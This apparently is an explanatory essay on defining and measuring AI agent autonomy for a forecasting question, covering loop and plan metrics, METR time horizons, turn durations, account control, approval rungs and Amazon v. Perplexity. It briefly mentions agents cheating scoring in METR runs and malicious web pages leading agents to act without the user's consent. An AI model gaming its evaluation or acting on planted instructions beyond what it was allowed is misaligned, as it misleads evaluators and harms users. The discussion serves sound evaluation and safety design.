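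An agent that rarely loops may still do poor work. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of those without. About two in five looping runs succeeded, so a single repeat should not disqualify an agent. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. A larger model's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

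Loop rate is therefore most useful for excluding empty activity. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) did this in a simple way, ending a run when the agent kept repeating the same or nearly the same commands without a significant change in context.

### Plan adherence and the trouble with reference plans

Plan adherence compares what an agent did with a plan. For a reference plan of M_i steps, Xu gives the formula

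PlanAdh_i = (1 / min(T_i, M_i)) × Σ 1{a_ij = p_ij}

The sum counts the steps j, from 1 to the smaller of T_i and M_i, at which the agent's action a_ij matches the planned step p_ij. Lassiter and Bent repeat the formula but wrongly describe it as the probability that the actions will complete the task.

The reference is the original four-step plan. Agent A matches the first three steps but then inspects row 212 instead of checking totals, so it scores 3/4, or 0.75. Agent B matches the same three steps and then reruns the program, so it also scores 0.75. The formula doesn't include anything after the fourth step, so the scores don't reflect how the agents later differed.

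A third agent, C, might receive a file with consistent dates. It lists the contents of the folder, then reads the file, writes the program, runs it and checks the totals. The extra first step shifts every later step out of position, so C scores 0 even though it carried out the whole plan in order.

Liu and colleagues use a more forgiving measure that compares broad phases. It takes the geometric mean of three fractions: the share of planned phases that appear, the share of planned phases that first appear in the right order, and the share of all phases, planned or present, that belong to the plan. If listing, reading and inspecting files all count as one phase, A and C score 1. B never reaches the check, so it scores (0.75 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.83.

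| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Loop rate, comparing calls only | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Loop rate, comparing calls and results | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Plan adherence, step by step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plan compliance, by phase | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |

Even phase scores can penalise good judgement. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, and its failed runs tended to follow the plan more closely than its successful ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. When told to patch a bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small reproduced it first anyway and lost marks for order. Some agents that followed the standard plan wrote faulty reproduction tests and then kept trying to make them pass. Without the plan, the same models skipped the tests and fixed the bugs, though the solutions may have been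 in their training data.

The standard plan was still useful overall. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, and two of them followed it significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones. Adherence to a good plan can be informative, but someone judging a consumer product has no reason to assume their own plan is the best one.

Jia and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing an agent's actions with its own plan, including any revisions. After its error, agent A's remaining plan was to inspect the row, rewrite the program, run it and check the totals, and it did all four. Plan quality is harder to judge. Before Jia and colleagues refined its instructions, their automated judge for plan quality was the least consistent of their judges across repeated runs, scoring 0.628 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It is safer to base a forecasting question on whether the plan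 changed in response to a result than on whether the plan was good.

### Evidence a judge can ask for

A judge can ask the agent for a plan at the start, which makes the rest of the run easier to interpret. The plan should be optional, since an agent can write an excellent plan and ignore it, or work well without showing one.

Requiring a minimum number of tool calls rules out a model that answers in one go. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) used a minimum of three, which agent B meets because it made seven calls. Only three of those calls differed in their inputs or results, so a minimum of five distinct calls would exclude it. The threshold is arbitrary, and a question should state it in advance.

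The best evidence of iteration is a change of plan after new information. The information must come from outside the model, and the next action must use it. If the model outputs "I'll try a different approach" and then repeats the same command, the plan has not changed.

Recovery from an error is the easiest such change to test. Xu defines a recovery rate as the share of runs with at least one tool failure that still end in success. This rate is 1/2 for agents A and B. It is undefined if nothing fails, so a judge may have to plant an obstacle, such as the second date format. Using a different obstacle in another run helps the judge detect whether the agent is following a fixed script. An agent that responds to a missing file and a malformed date with the same retry is not using the error message. In a test of planning alone, it can be enough for the agent to change its approach sensibly and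 then report clearly that it failed. How often the agent must succeed is a separate choice.

A criterion based on this evidence could read:

> Given only a goal and no further input from the user, the system makes at least five tool calls that differ in their inputs or results. When a result rules out its next planned step, it uses that result to choose a different action. It then stops with an answer or an explanation of why it couldn't reach one.

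The wording sets no minimum duration. Agent A passes and agent B fails. A version of BabyAGI that only simulates executing tasks fails, and so does o1 without tools. An agent built on o1 could pass even if its reasoning stayed hidden. Nothing went wrong in agent C's first run, so it needs another with a fault planted in the file.

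## Setting how long the agent must work alone

Manifold's extended-work test required work "over a notable amount of time", and the only figure its creator gave was 30 minutes. The phrase could mean how long the agent runs, how long a person would need for the same task, or how long the agent goes without human intervention. The same product can pass on one reading and fail on another.

### One job, three durations

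Suppose a user asks two agents for a program that reads a year of bank statements, sorts the spending into categories and draws a chart for each month. The job would take a freelance programmer two hours. The slower agent takes 36 minutes. After 14 minutes it stops to ask how to treat transfers between the user's own accounts, and the user answers at once. The faster agent writes an equally good program in six minutes and asks nothing.

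| Reading | Slower agent | Faster agent | Who passes at 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 36 minutes | 6 minutes | Only the slower agent |
| Human time for the task | 2 hours | 2 hours | Both |
| Longest stretch without the user | 22 minutes | 6 minutes | Neither |

Measuring by clock time gives the strangest result, because the agent that did the same work sooner and with less help fails. The faster agent works 20 times as fast as the programmer, so it would work for 30 minutes only on a job that takes the programmer ten hours. The slower agent would need a job that takes the programmer only 100 minutes. A clock threshold therefore requires a faster agent to do a harder task.

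An agent's speed can also change without any change in its ability. Anthropic offers a "Fast Mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast as the standard version. A run that spent 40 minutes generating text would take 16 minutes in Fast Mode and miss the threshold, even though the same model did the same work. So a forecaster who expects faster chips would have a reason to lower the probability of YES.

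Timing the gaps between interventions has the same flaw, although it does take the slower agent's question into account. For a fixed job, counting the interventions is fairer because the agent's speed doesn't affect the count. The faster agent needed none and the slower agent needed one.

Measuring by human task time treats the two agents equally, but it only makes sense if the agent completes the task. An agent that gives up on a two-hour task after six minutes hasn't done two hours' worth of work. This reading therefore adds a success requirement that the original test lacked, and the question's author has to decide how much success is enough.

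### How METR measures human task time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of this kind. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which a statistical model predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.

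METR first measures how long people take to complete the tasks. It contracts skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

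The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. In a March 2026 post on its methods, METR gives the curve as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

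Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon, h, of 12 hours. The first has β = 1 and an 80% horizon of three hours, while the second has β = 0.6 and an 80% horizon of only about 71 minutes. On a two-hour job, the curve predicts success 86% of the time for the first agent and 75% for the second.

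According to METR, a time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up. Agents are also compared with people new to the project, such as freelancers, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

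How long a task takes a person is easily confused with how long an agent can run, but an agent might finish a four-hour human task in 20 minutes. METR's finding that task length doubles every seven months is about the human time. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis of how companies use Claude Code, cites that finding and wrongly infers from it that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

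### The latest estimates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a suite of 228 tasks. The table shows five of those models, plus Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured soon afterwards.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
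| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows predate a March 3, 2026 correction by METR. METR's fitting procedure had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. This made 50% horizons too long for the strongest models, but the penalty generally made 80% horizons too short. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

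METR's own checks show how much the shape of the fitted curve affects the horizon. When METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as though it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical record was better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

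The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and none was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the suite was nearly saturated, which made it hard to tell strong models apart. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but she thought it showed that her January forecast of a 24-hour frontier horizon by the end of 2026 was much too conservative.

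On November 20, 2026, METR published results under a title that describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

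Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human times that METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours.

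Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across the 228 tasks, difficulty for AI systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Raising a threshold from 10 to 30 minutes of human time therefore makes little difference, at least for software tasks, but raising it from 30 minutes to two hours makes a real difference.

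### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured the elapsed time in each turn before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. This turn duration is close to the third reading of "a notable amount of time", the time the agent works without human intervention.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

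Given these figures, whether Claude Code met a 30-minute threshold depends on whether the definition requires a product to *typically* run that long or only to be *able* to. Its typical turn was far shorter than 30 minutes. A few turns of that length in every ten thousand would satisfy the weaker requirement, and somebody could probably have found one in September.

Anthropic calls turn duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy" because several changes affect it at once. A more capable model can finish the same work sooner, and subagents (extra agents that handle parts of a job in parallel) also shorten turns. More ambitious requests lengthen them. New users' habits also affect turn duration, and experienced users cut turns short by interrupting more often.

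An agent may also take a long turn because it is working poorly. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 17% of the time because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude stopped itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). In another 12% of cases, it needed a password or other access that a better model could not have supplied.

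Anthropic compared its results with METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours at the time. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration was about 42 minutes. Much of the apparent gap arises because METR's figure is how long tasks take humans, while Anthropic's is how long the agent runs. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR's agents also worked without user interruptions or real-world consequences.

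Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts Claude's actions after each prompt instead of measuring time. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude averaged around 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes took more than 100. It took about five per prompt for users it rated as novices at their task and about 12 for experts. A faster model would not change these counts. However, an agent that took ten steps on a job that needed three would score higher than one that took three, and the study leaves out non-interactive use, where the longest unattended runs probably occur.

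Jellyfish Research reports longer runs than Anthropic did, with a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in data from spring 2026. This doesn't show that runs doubled in length, because Jellyfish's customers are companies and it counts "wall minutes", which include time when the agent was idle. Its median of one minute is the smallest value its formula can produce.

### Forecasting products and evaluating models

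METR's time horizon suits an evaluation of models because it holds the tasks constant, removes the user, and gives a result in units people understand. A forecasting question that relies on it should specify the version of the task suite, because the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1. That revision alone would have changed the answer to whether GPT-5 had a three-hour horizon from NO to YES. The question should also specify how it resolves if METR never measures the model. METR does not cover every release, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

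The time horizon is a poor guide to consumer products. A company could build an assistant on a model with a 12-hour horizon and make it ask for approval every two minutes. Ordinary work is also less tidy than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. He put the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

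Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. He extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a separate index of benchmark scores, and METR did not measure it. Some of the tasks inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. But even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a forecaster who expected an office assistant to match a 26-hour horizon would be far too optimistic.

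Turn duration measures how much independence people actually give a product. It is useful for tracking one product over time, if the company keeps publishing the data. But it is a weak condition for a forecast, because outsiders cannot check the figure and the company can change it by altering a default setting.

For a forecast about products, the best test is a fixed job that takes a person a known amount of time. The product must do the job on settings an ordinary user can select, with a limit on interventions. Its running time then matters only as a maximum, so that a test doesn't go on for days.

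The time a person needs for a job is hard to estimate. METR found that about 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A job that someone guesses will take two hours could therefore take 30 minutes or eight hours. A question writer can reduce this error by having three or four people do the job before trading starts and publishing their times. A two-hour threshold also lies beyond the flat region that Fithian found, so passing it would be informative.

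### Agents that wait

Some agents stay on for days but work only in short bursts. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide to coding agents, lists looping, background and scheduled modes in Claude Code, and the Automations feature in OpenAI's Codex. The guide also describes setups that turn a schedule or a backlog into continuous work, with a person stepping in only when something fails. Such an agent can easily go 30 minutes without its user, but it is hard to decide how much of that time it spent working.

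Suppose a user asks an agent to watch for a cheap flight. The agent spends five seconds checking the fare every ten minutes and is idle in between. After a day it has made 144 checks.

| What the judge counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Time since the user's request | 24 hours |
| Minutes with any activity | 144 minutes |
| Time spent checking | 12 minutes |
| Longest continuous activity | 5 seconds |

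The second row follows Jellyfish's definition of "active minutes", which counts a whole minute if it contains any sign of activity. With a 30-minute threshold, the agent passes by the first two counts and fails by the others.

Human task time gives a clearer answer. Under METR's rule for long tasks, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them separately. By the same rule, if a person needs 30 seconds to look up a fare, the flight watcher has done a 30-second task 144 times. The watcher should therefore fail a test of extended work, even though it is highly independent, like the routine health checks in Anthropic's data. An ordinary timer and a short script could do the same job.

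Waiting can also be part of a longer task. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish. If the agent then read the test results and repaired its code, the wait was part of the task, and a programmer would have had to wait for the tests too. Another agent in the sample was running a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything.

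The two cases differ in whether the agent uses what it learned before it paused. An assistant planning a holiday might find on Monday that fares have risen and move the trip back a week. On Thursday it might find that the hotel is full for the new dates and choose another town. Thursday's work depends on Monday's decision, so nobody could split the task into separate checks. The assistant may have been active for only four minutes in total, but the same planning might have taken a person three hours.

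Time spent waiting for a machine to finish, a price to change or a date to arrive should not count as work, but it should not end the run either. If the agent cannot continue until the user answers a question, the unattended run ends when it asks, even if the product still shows the task as "in progress". If the agent can continue with other parts of the job, it is still working alone until it has nothing left to do without the answer.

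A criterion for duration could read:

> Given one goal, the system completes a single connected task that would take a skilled person new to it at least two hours. The user sends no further message, approval or correction before the system finishes. Idle time and repetitions of a shorter task do not count towards the two hours. The system has no minimum running time.

The faster of the two agents that wrote the bank-statement program passes after six minutes. The holiday assistant passes if it can book or hand over the finished plan without asking for consent, and the flight watcher fails however long it runs. The slower agent fails because it asked about transfers. That may be too strict, since a careful human freelancer would probably have asked the same thing. An author who agrees could allow one clarifying question before the agent has done any substantial work. The slower agent would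 still fail because it asked after 14 minutes, but it would have passed if it had asked at the start.

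## Deciding what counts as control of a computer or account

The control test in Manifold's question depends on what the system can operate, not how long it works. An agent can finish a two-hour job without touching anything that belongs to its user. Of the creator's two examples, a purchase through the user's Amazon account is one action in one shop, while free use of the pointer covers almost everything a person does at a desk. A judge therefore has wide discretion over the cases in between.

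### How an agent reaches a user's accounts

The most general way for an agent to control a computer is through the screen. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which returns an action, such as a click at a certain position or some text to type. The scaffold carries out the action with the pointer or keyboard, then repeats the process with a new screenshot. This works on almost any program a person could use, and the program's maker doesn't have to cooperate. But it is slow, and a click can land on the wrong button if the page moves after the screenshot.

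Some agents operate only a web browser. The browser may run on the user's machine, as Perplexity's Comet does, or on the company's. These agents can use the text and layout of a page as well as a picture of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe an extension that lets ChatGPT complete tasks in browsers people already have, such as Microsoft Edge and Brave.

A connector links the agent to an app's API, so the agent calls a named function instead of looking for a button. The agent can do only what the available functions allow. ChatGPT's iCloud connector, for example, can search a user's email and update calendar events. Since August 2026, ChatGPT's desktop browser has also been able to use tools that some websites offer directly to agents, which work like connectors built into the page.

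Stored credentials and payment methods let an agent do more through each of these routes. A browser agent that signs in to an online shop with the user's saved password can do most of what the account holder can, perhaps including paying with a card on file, whereas without a login it can do only what any visitor can.

A definition of control should name the changes an agent can make to a computer or account, regardless of how it makes them. The method of access is a poor guide to how much control the agent has. An agent using a signed-in browser can delete a mailbox, while one using a connector to the same mailbox may only be able to search it. An agent can also place the same order with one call to a shop's API or twenty clicks on its website.

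### One purchase, screen by screen

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a box of dishwasher tablets for under $15 from a shop where the user has an account. The agent has only screenshots, a pointer and a keyboard.

| | What the screenshot shows | What the agent does | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's home page | Clicks the search box, types "dishwasher tablets" and presses Enter | Nothing |
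| 2 | A list of results | Scrolls down and opens a box of 60 for $12.50 | Nothing |
| 3 | The product page, with monthly delivery already selected | Switches to a single purchase and adds the box to the basket | The basket has one item |
| 4 | The basket | Clicks "Check out" | Nothing |
| 5 | A sign-in form | Asks the user to sign in, or uses a saved login | The agent can change the account |
| 6 | The saved address and card, and a total of $14.30 | Compares the total with the limit and asks for approval | Nothing |
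| 7 | The same page, after the user approves | Clicks "Place order" | The shop charges the card |
| 8 | An order number | Reports the number and stops | Nothing |

Each row takes at least one screenshot, or several if it involves scrolling or typing. The model that chooses the clicks usually doesn't run on the user's computer. Comet, for example, sends screenshots of the browser from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

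Most of this activity has little to do with control. Before the sign-in at row 5, the agent does only what any visitor to the website could do. After it, a stray click could change the delivery address or cancel another order, and at row 7 the agent makes a payment. A connector could replace the first four rows with a single call, but the agent would still need the user's account and a way to pay.

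Row 3 also shows why a judge should look at what the user is approving. If the agent had left monthly delivery selected, an approval screen with only the item and the total would have looked the same, and the user would have consented to a repeating charge. The order number in row 8 matters too. OpenAI warns that approving a purchase doesn't confirm the order and advises users to check for the shop's own confirmation.

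### Whose computer, and what kind of change

An agent may work on a computer that its maker hosts. OpenAI's dots, always-on assistants inside ChatGPT, have their own browser on OpenAI's machines, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a security news site. Opening programs on that computer gives a dot no control over anything the user owns, so that alone should not pass the control test. A dot that signs in to the user's shopping account does control an account, and the charge on the user's card is the same wherever the browser runs. A definition limited to the user's own machine would include Comet but exclude a dot that made the same purchase.

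A definition also has to separate reading from writing. In a comment, the Manifold question's creator blurred the two by counting any personal assistant that "gets access to important computer systems". By that standard, a tool that can only read a bank statement would pass. ChatGPT has such a tool, Finances, which connects to US users' financial accounts to explain their spending and investments. A leak from it could be very damaging, but reading a balance is not controlling an account. The question's main text required the power to "directly control", which implies write access. The AI Agent Index's criteria also required write access.

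The remaining choice is whether to accept one fixed action or require free use of programs. Either was enough under Manifold's question. A middle position is to require a task that the maker has not built a specific function for. A judge can check this by choosing the task on the day of the test, such as removing one item from an unshipped order and sending the rest to a different saved address. A tool that can only reorder a product will fail, but an agent that can navigate an account has a fair chance of passing.

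### Approval steps and reversibility

When an agent needs the user's approval before a payment, the two share the work. This arrangement is easier to judge on a scale based on who performs the action and when the user consents, with a separate rating for how easily someone could undo the result.

| Rung | What the agent does | Example that is easy to undo | Example that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
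| 1. Drafts | Prepares material, and the user acts on it | A shopping list | A letter of resignation |
| 2. Hands over | Operates the software up to the decisive step, which the user performs | A newsletter sign-up | A bank transfer |
| 3. Acts on approval | Performs each action after the user approves it | Moving a calendar event | Buying a non-refundable ticket |
| 4. Acts on standing permission | Performs any action of a kind the user has already allowed | Adding events to a calendar | Buying groceries up to $100 a week |
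| 5. Acts unsupervised | Decides and acts without prior limits, and the user may read the log | Filing email into folders | Selling shares |

Safin and Balta's five levels of access, described earlier, rank changes that are hard to undo above those that are easy to undo. Rating reversibility separately makes it possible to describe products that file email unsupervised but hand bank transfers over to the user. Reversibility also depends on the other party and on timing. Many shops will cancel an order before it ships, but few airlines will refund a non-refundable ticket.

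The dispute over "direct control" concerns rung 3. Someone who bet on NO could argue that if every payment needs the user's consent, the user controls the payment and the agent only fills in forms. The Manifold criteria describe this test as autonomy "over important computer systems", which a system that must ask permission seems to lack. Someone who bet on YES could reply that the agent still controls the purchase, even if it has to wait for permission, because it finds the product, works through the checkout and places the order. The market's creator also wrote that an AI that "could make a purchase" would count, and never said it had to do so without asking.

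The YES side has the better reading of that text. "Directly" describes how the system acts on the account, and an agent on rung 3 acts on it without the user operating it. An agent on rung 2 doesn't count as controlling payments, because the user performs the step that spends the money. An author who wants to require purchases made without consent should state that as a separate condition, because readers won't reliably infer it from "control".

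Approval steps that look the same to the user can also differ in whether the agent could proceed without consent. One agent may lack something it needs, such as a card number, until the user consents. Another may already have everything it needs, but its maker has trained or instructed it to ask first. A mistake or a malicious web page could lead the second agent to act without asking. For a forecast, both belong on rung 3, but a safety reviewer should treat the second as able to act alone.

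### How Dots sign in and pay

OpenAI released dots in September 2026, and their permissions now span several levels of control. Since December 2, a dot has been able to sign in to supported websites with a login saved in ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that the model isn't shown the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so a single approval can cover many visits.

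Users can also decide which sites a dot may open. Under the "Always ask" setting, the dot needs consent before it opens each new site. OpenAI advises against "Always allow". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences for what a dot does, and a separate check before the dot acts. The same dot could therefore ask one tester for consent more often than another, so a judge should record the settings.

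OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for payments on November 13. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Once the user has saved a card, the dot must show the proposed purchase, the full price and the card it will charge. The user approves each purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The payment network then creates a token, which is a stand-in card number with its own expiry date and security code. The dot pays with the token and the charge goes to the real card, but neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number.

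| What the dot does | What the user must do | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new website under "Always ask" | Approve the site | 3 |
| Signs in with a saved login | Approve the login | 3 |
| Returns to that website during the same session | Nothing | 4 |
| Pays through Wallet | Review the purchase and pass a security check | 3 |
| Reaches a password change or money transfer | Take over and do it | 2 |

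Wallet's check is of the stronger kind, because the dot has no usable card number until the user approves. But it may not cover every purchase. If the user has already stored a card with a shop, a dot signed in there might be able to order without Wallet. The safeguard would then be that the dot is designed to ask before a payment or booking. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

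A dot can show considerable initiative and still need the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago. It checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, then starts a refund claim "once you approve". Elsewhere in ChatGPT, plugins default to "Allow low-risk actions", which puts routine use of a connected account on rung 4. ChatGPT still needs consent to email a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data.

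These rules will probably loosen. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control. A forecasting question that requires purchases on rung 4 would therefore mostly test when companies and payment networks drop an approval step that agents may already be good enough to do without.

### The voice assistant that may already have passed

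The Amazon example has an awkward precedent from years before the Manifold question. Amazon's *Alexa, what are your Prime Day deals?*, a press release for the sale of July 12, 2016, announced that members could order tens of millions of products through Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Fortune (2016) dated the change to July 1 and noted that Alexa could previously only reorder things the user had already bought.

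To order by voice through Amazon's Echo, customers needed a Prime membership, a 1-Click payment method and voice purchasing switched on in the Alexa app, according to MarTech's *Amazon finally enables product orders through Echo*. A four-digit confirmation code was optional. When a customer placed an order, Amazon first looked for suitable products in their purchase history. In March 2017, Amazon extended voice ordering to Prime Now, its two-hour delivery service. According to Retail Dive, Alexa would recommend a product, add it to the order once the customer confirmed it, and automatically choose the next available delivery slot.

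Alexa's voice purchasing is hard to exclude under the literal criteria. Amazon is an established firm by the creator's definition, and setting up voice purchasing took no special skill. Alexa could make a purchase online using a user's Amazon account, which is almost word for word the example given, and the control test explicitly did not require planning or iteration. A trader could object that Alexa in 2016 was not "AI" in the sense people meant after ChatGPT, but the question included no definition of the term.

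The best argument against counting Alexa's ability to reorder nappies is that the answer would already have been YES when the question was asked, which would have made the question pointless. The title asked whether a product *would be* released by the end of 2024. The creator also thought that a consumer-grade autonomous AI would be "a big deal" if a young company released one, and that description doesn't fit a way to reorder nappies. Alexa also had no general control over the customer's account. It could only place orders in Amazon's own shop, through a function Amazon had built for that purpose.

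This reply makes clear what the creator meant, and the NO resolution fits it. But the wording still needs fixing, because the criteria don't distinguish a built-in function from general power. Stricter approval rules wouldn't fix this. A rule against security checks would exclude a dot paying through Wallet in 2026, which needs a face scan or similar check for every payment, but would still include Alexa, which in 2016 needed only speech to place an order if the confirmation code was switched off.

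Requiring the system to find its own way through the task works better:

> The system can make changes on the user's computer or in one of the user's online accounts, wherever the system runs. The user states the result they want, and the system chooses and performs the steps without using a function that its maker built for that particular task. The user may sign in and may approve a payment or another change that is hard to undo, but performs no other step.

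A dot that buys a sweater through Wallet passes if it operates the shop's website itself, and Comet passes on the same condition. Alexa's voice ordering and read-only connectors fail. A dot also fails if the chosen task is a bank transfer, because the user has to take over, so the author should specify an ordinary purchase or account change. To require rung 4, the author can delete the clause that lets the user approve actions.

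### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In 2026 a US appeals court had to decide who is using an Amazon account when an AI agent shops through it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon at the user's direction. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter in late 2025 demanding that it stop, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026). Amazon sued in November 2025.

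Amazon's main claim against Perplexity was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also brought a parallel claim under California's computer crime law.

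Amazon's strongest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling by the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling means that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that the third party breaks the law if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon also objected that Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a person and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Amazon argued that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages, and noted that Perplexity itself had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

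Perplexity answered that the Assistant acts no differently from a person visiting the shop with a browser. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari, which fills in an address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Perplexity called Amazon's theory an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress aimed at "breaking and entering", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

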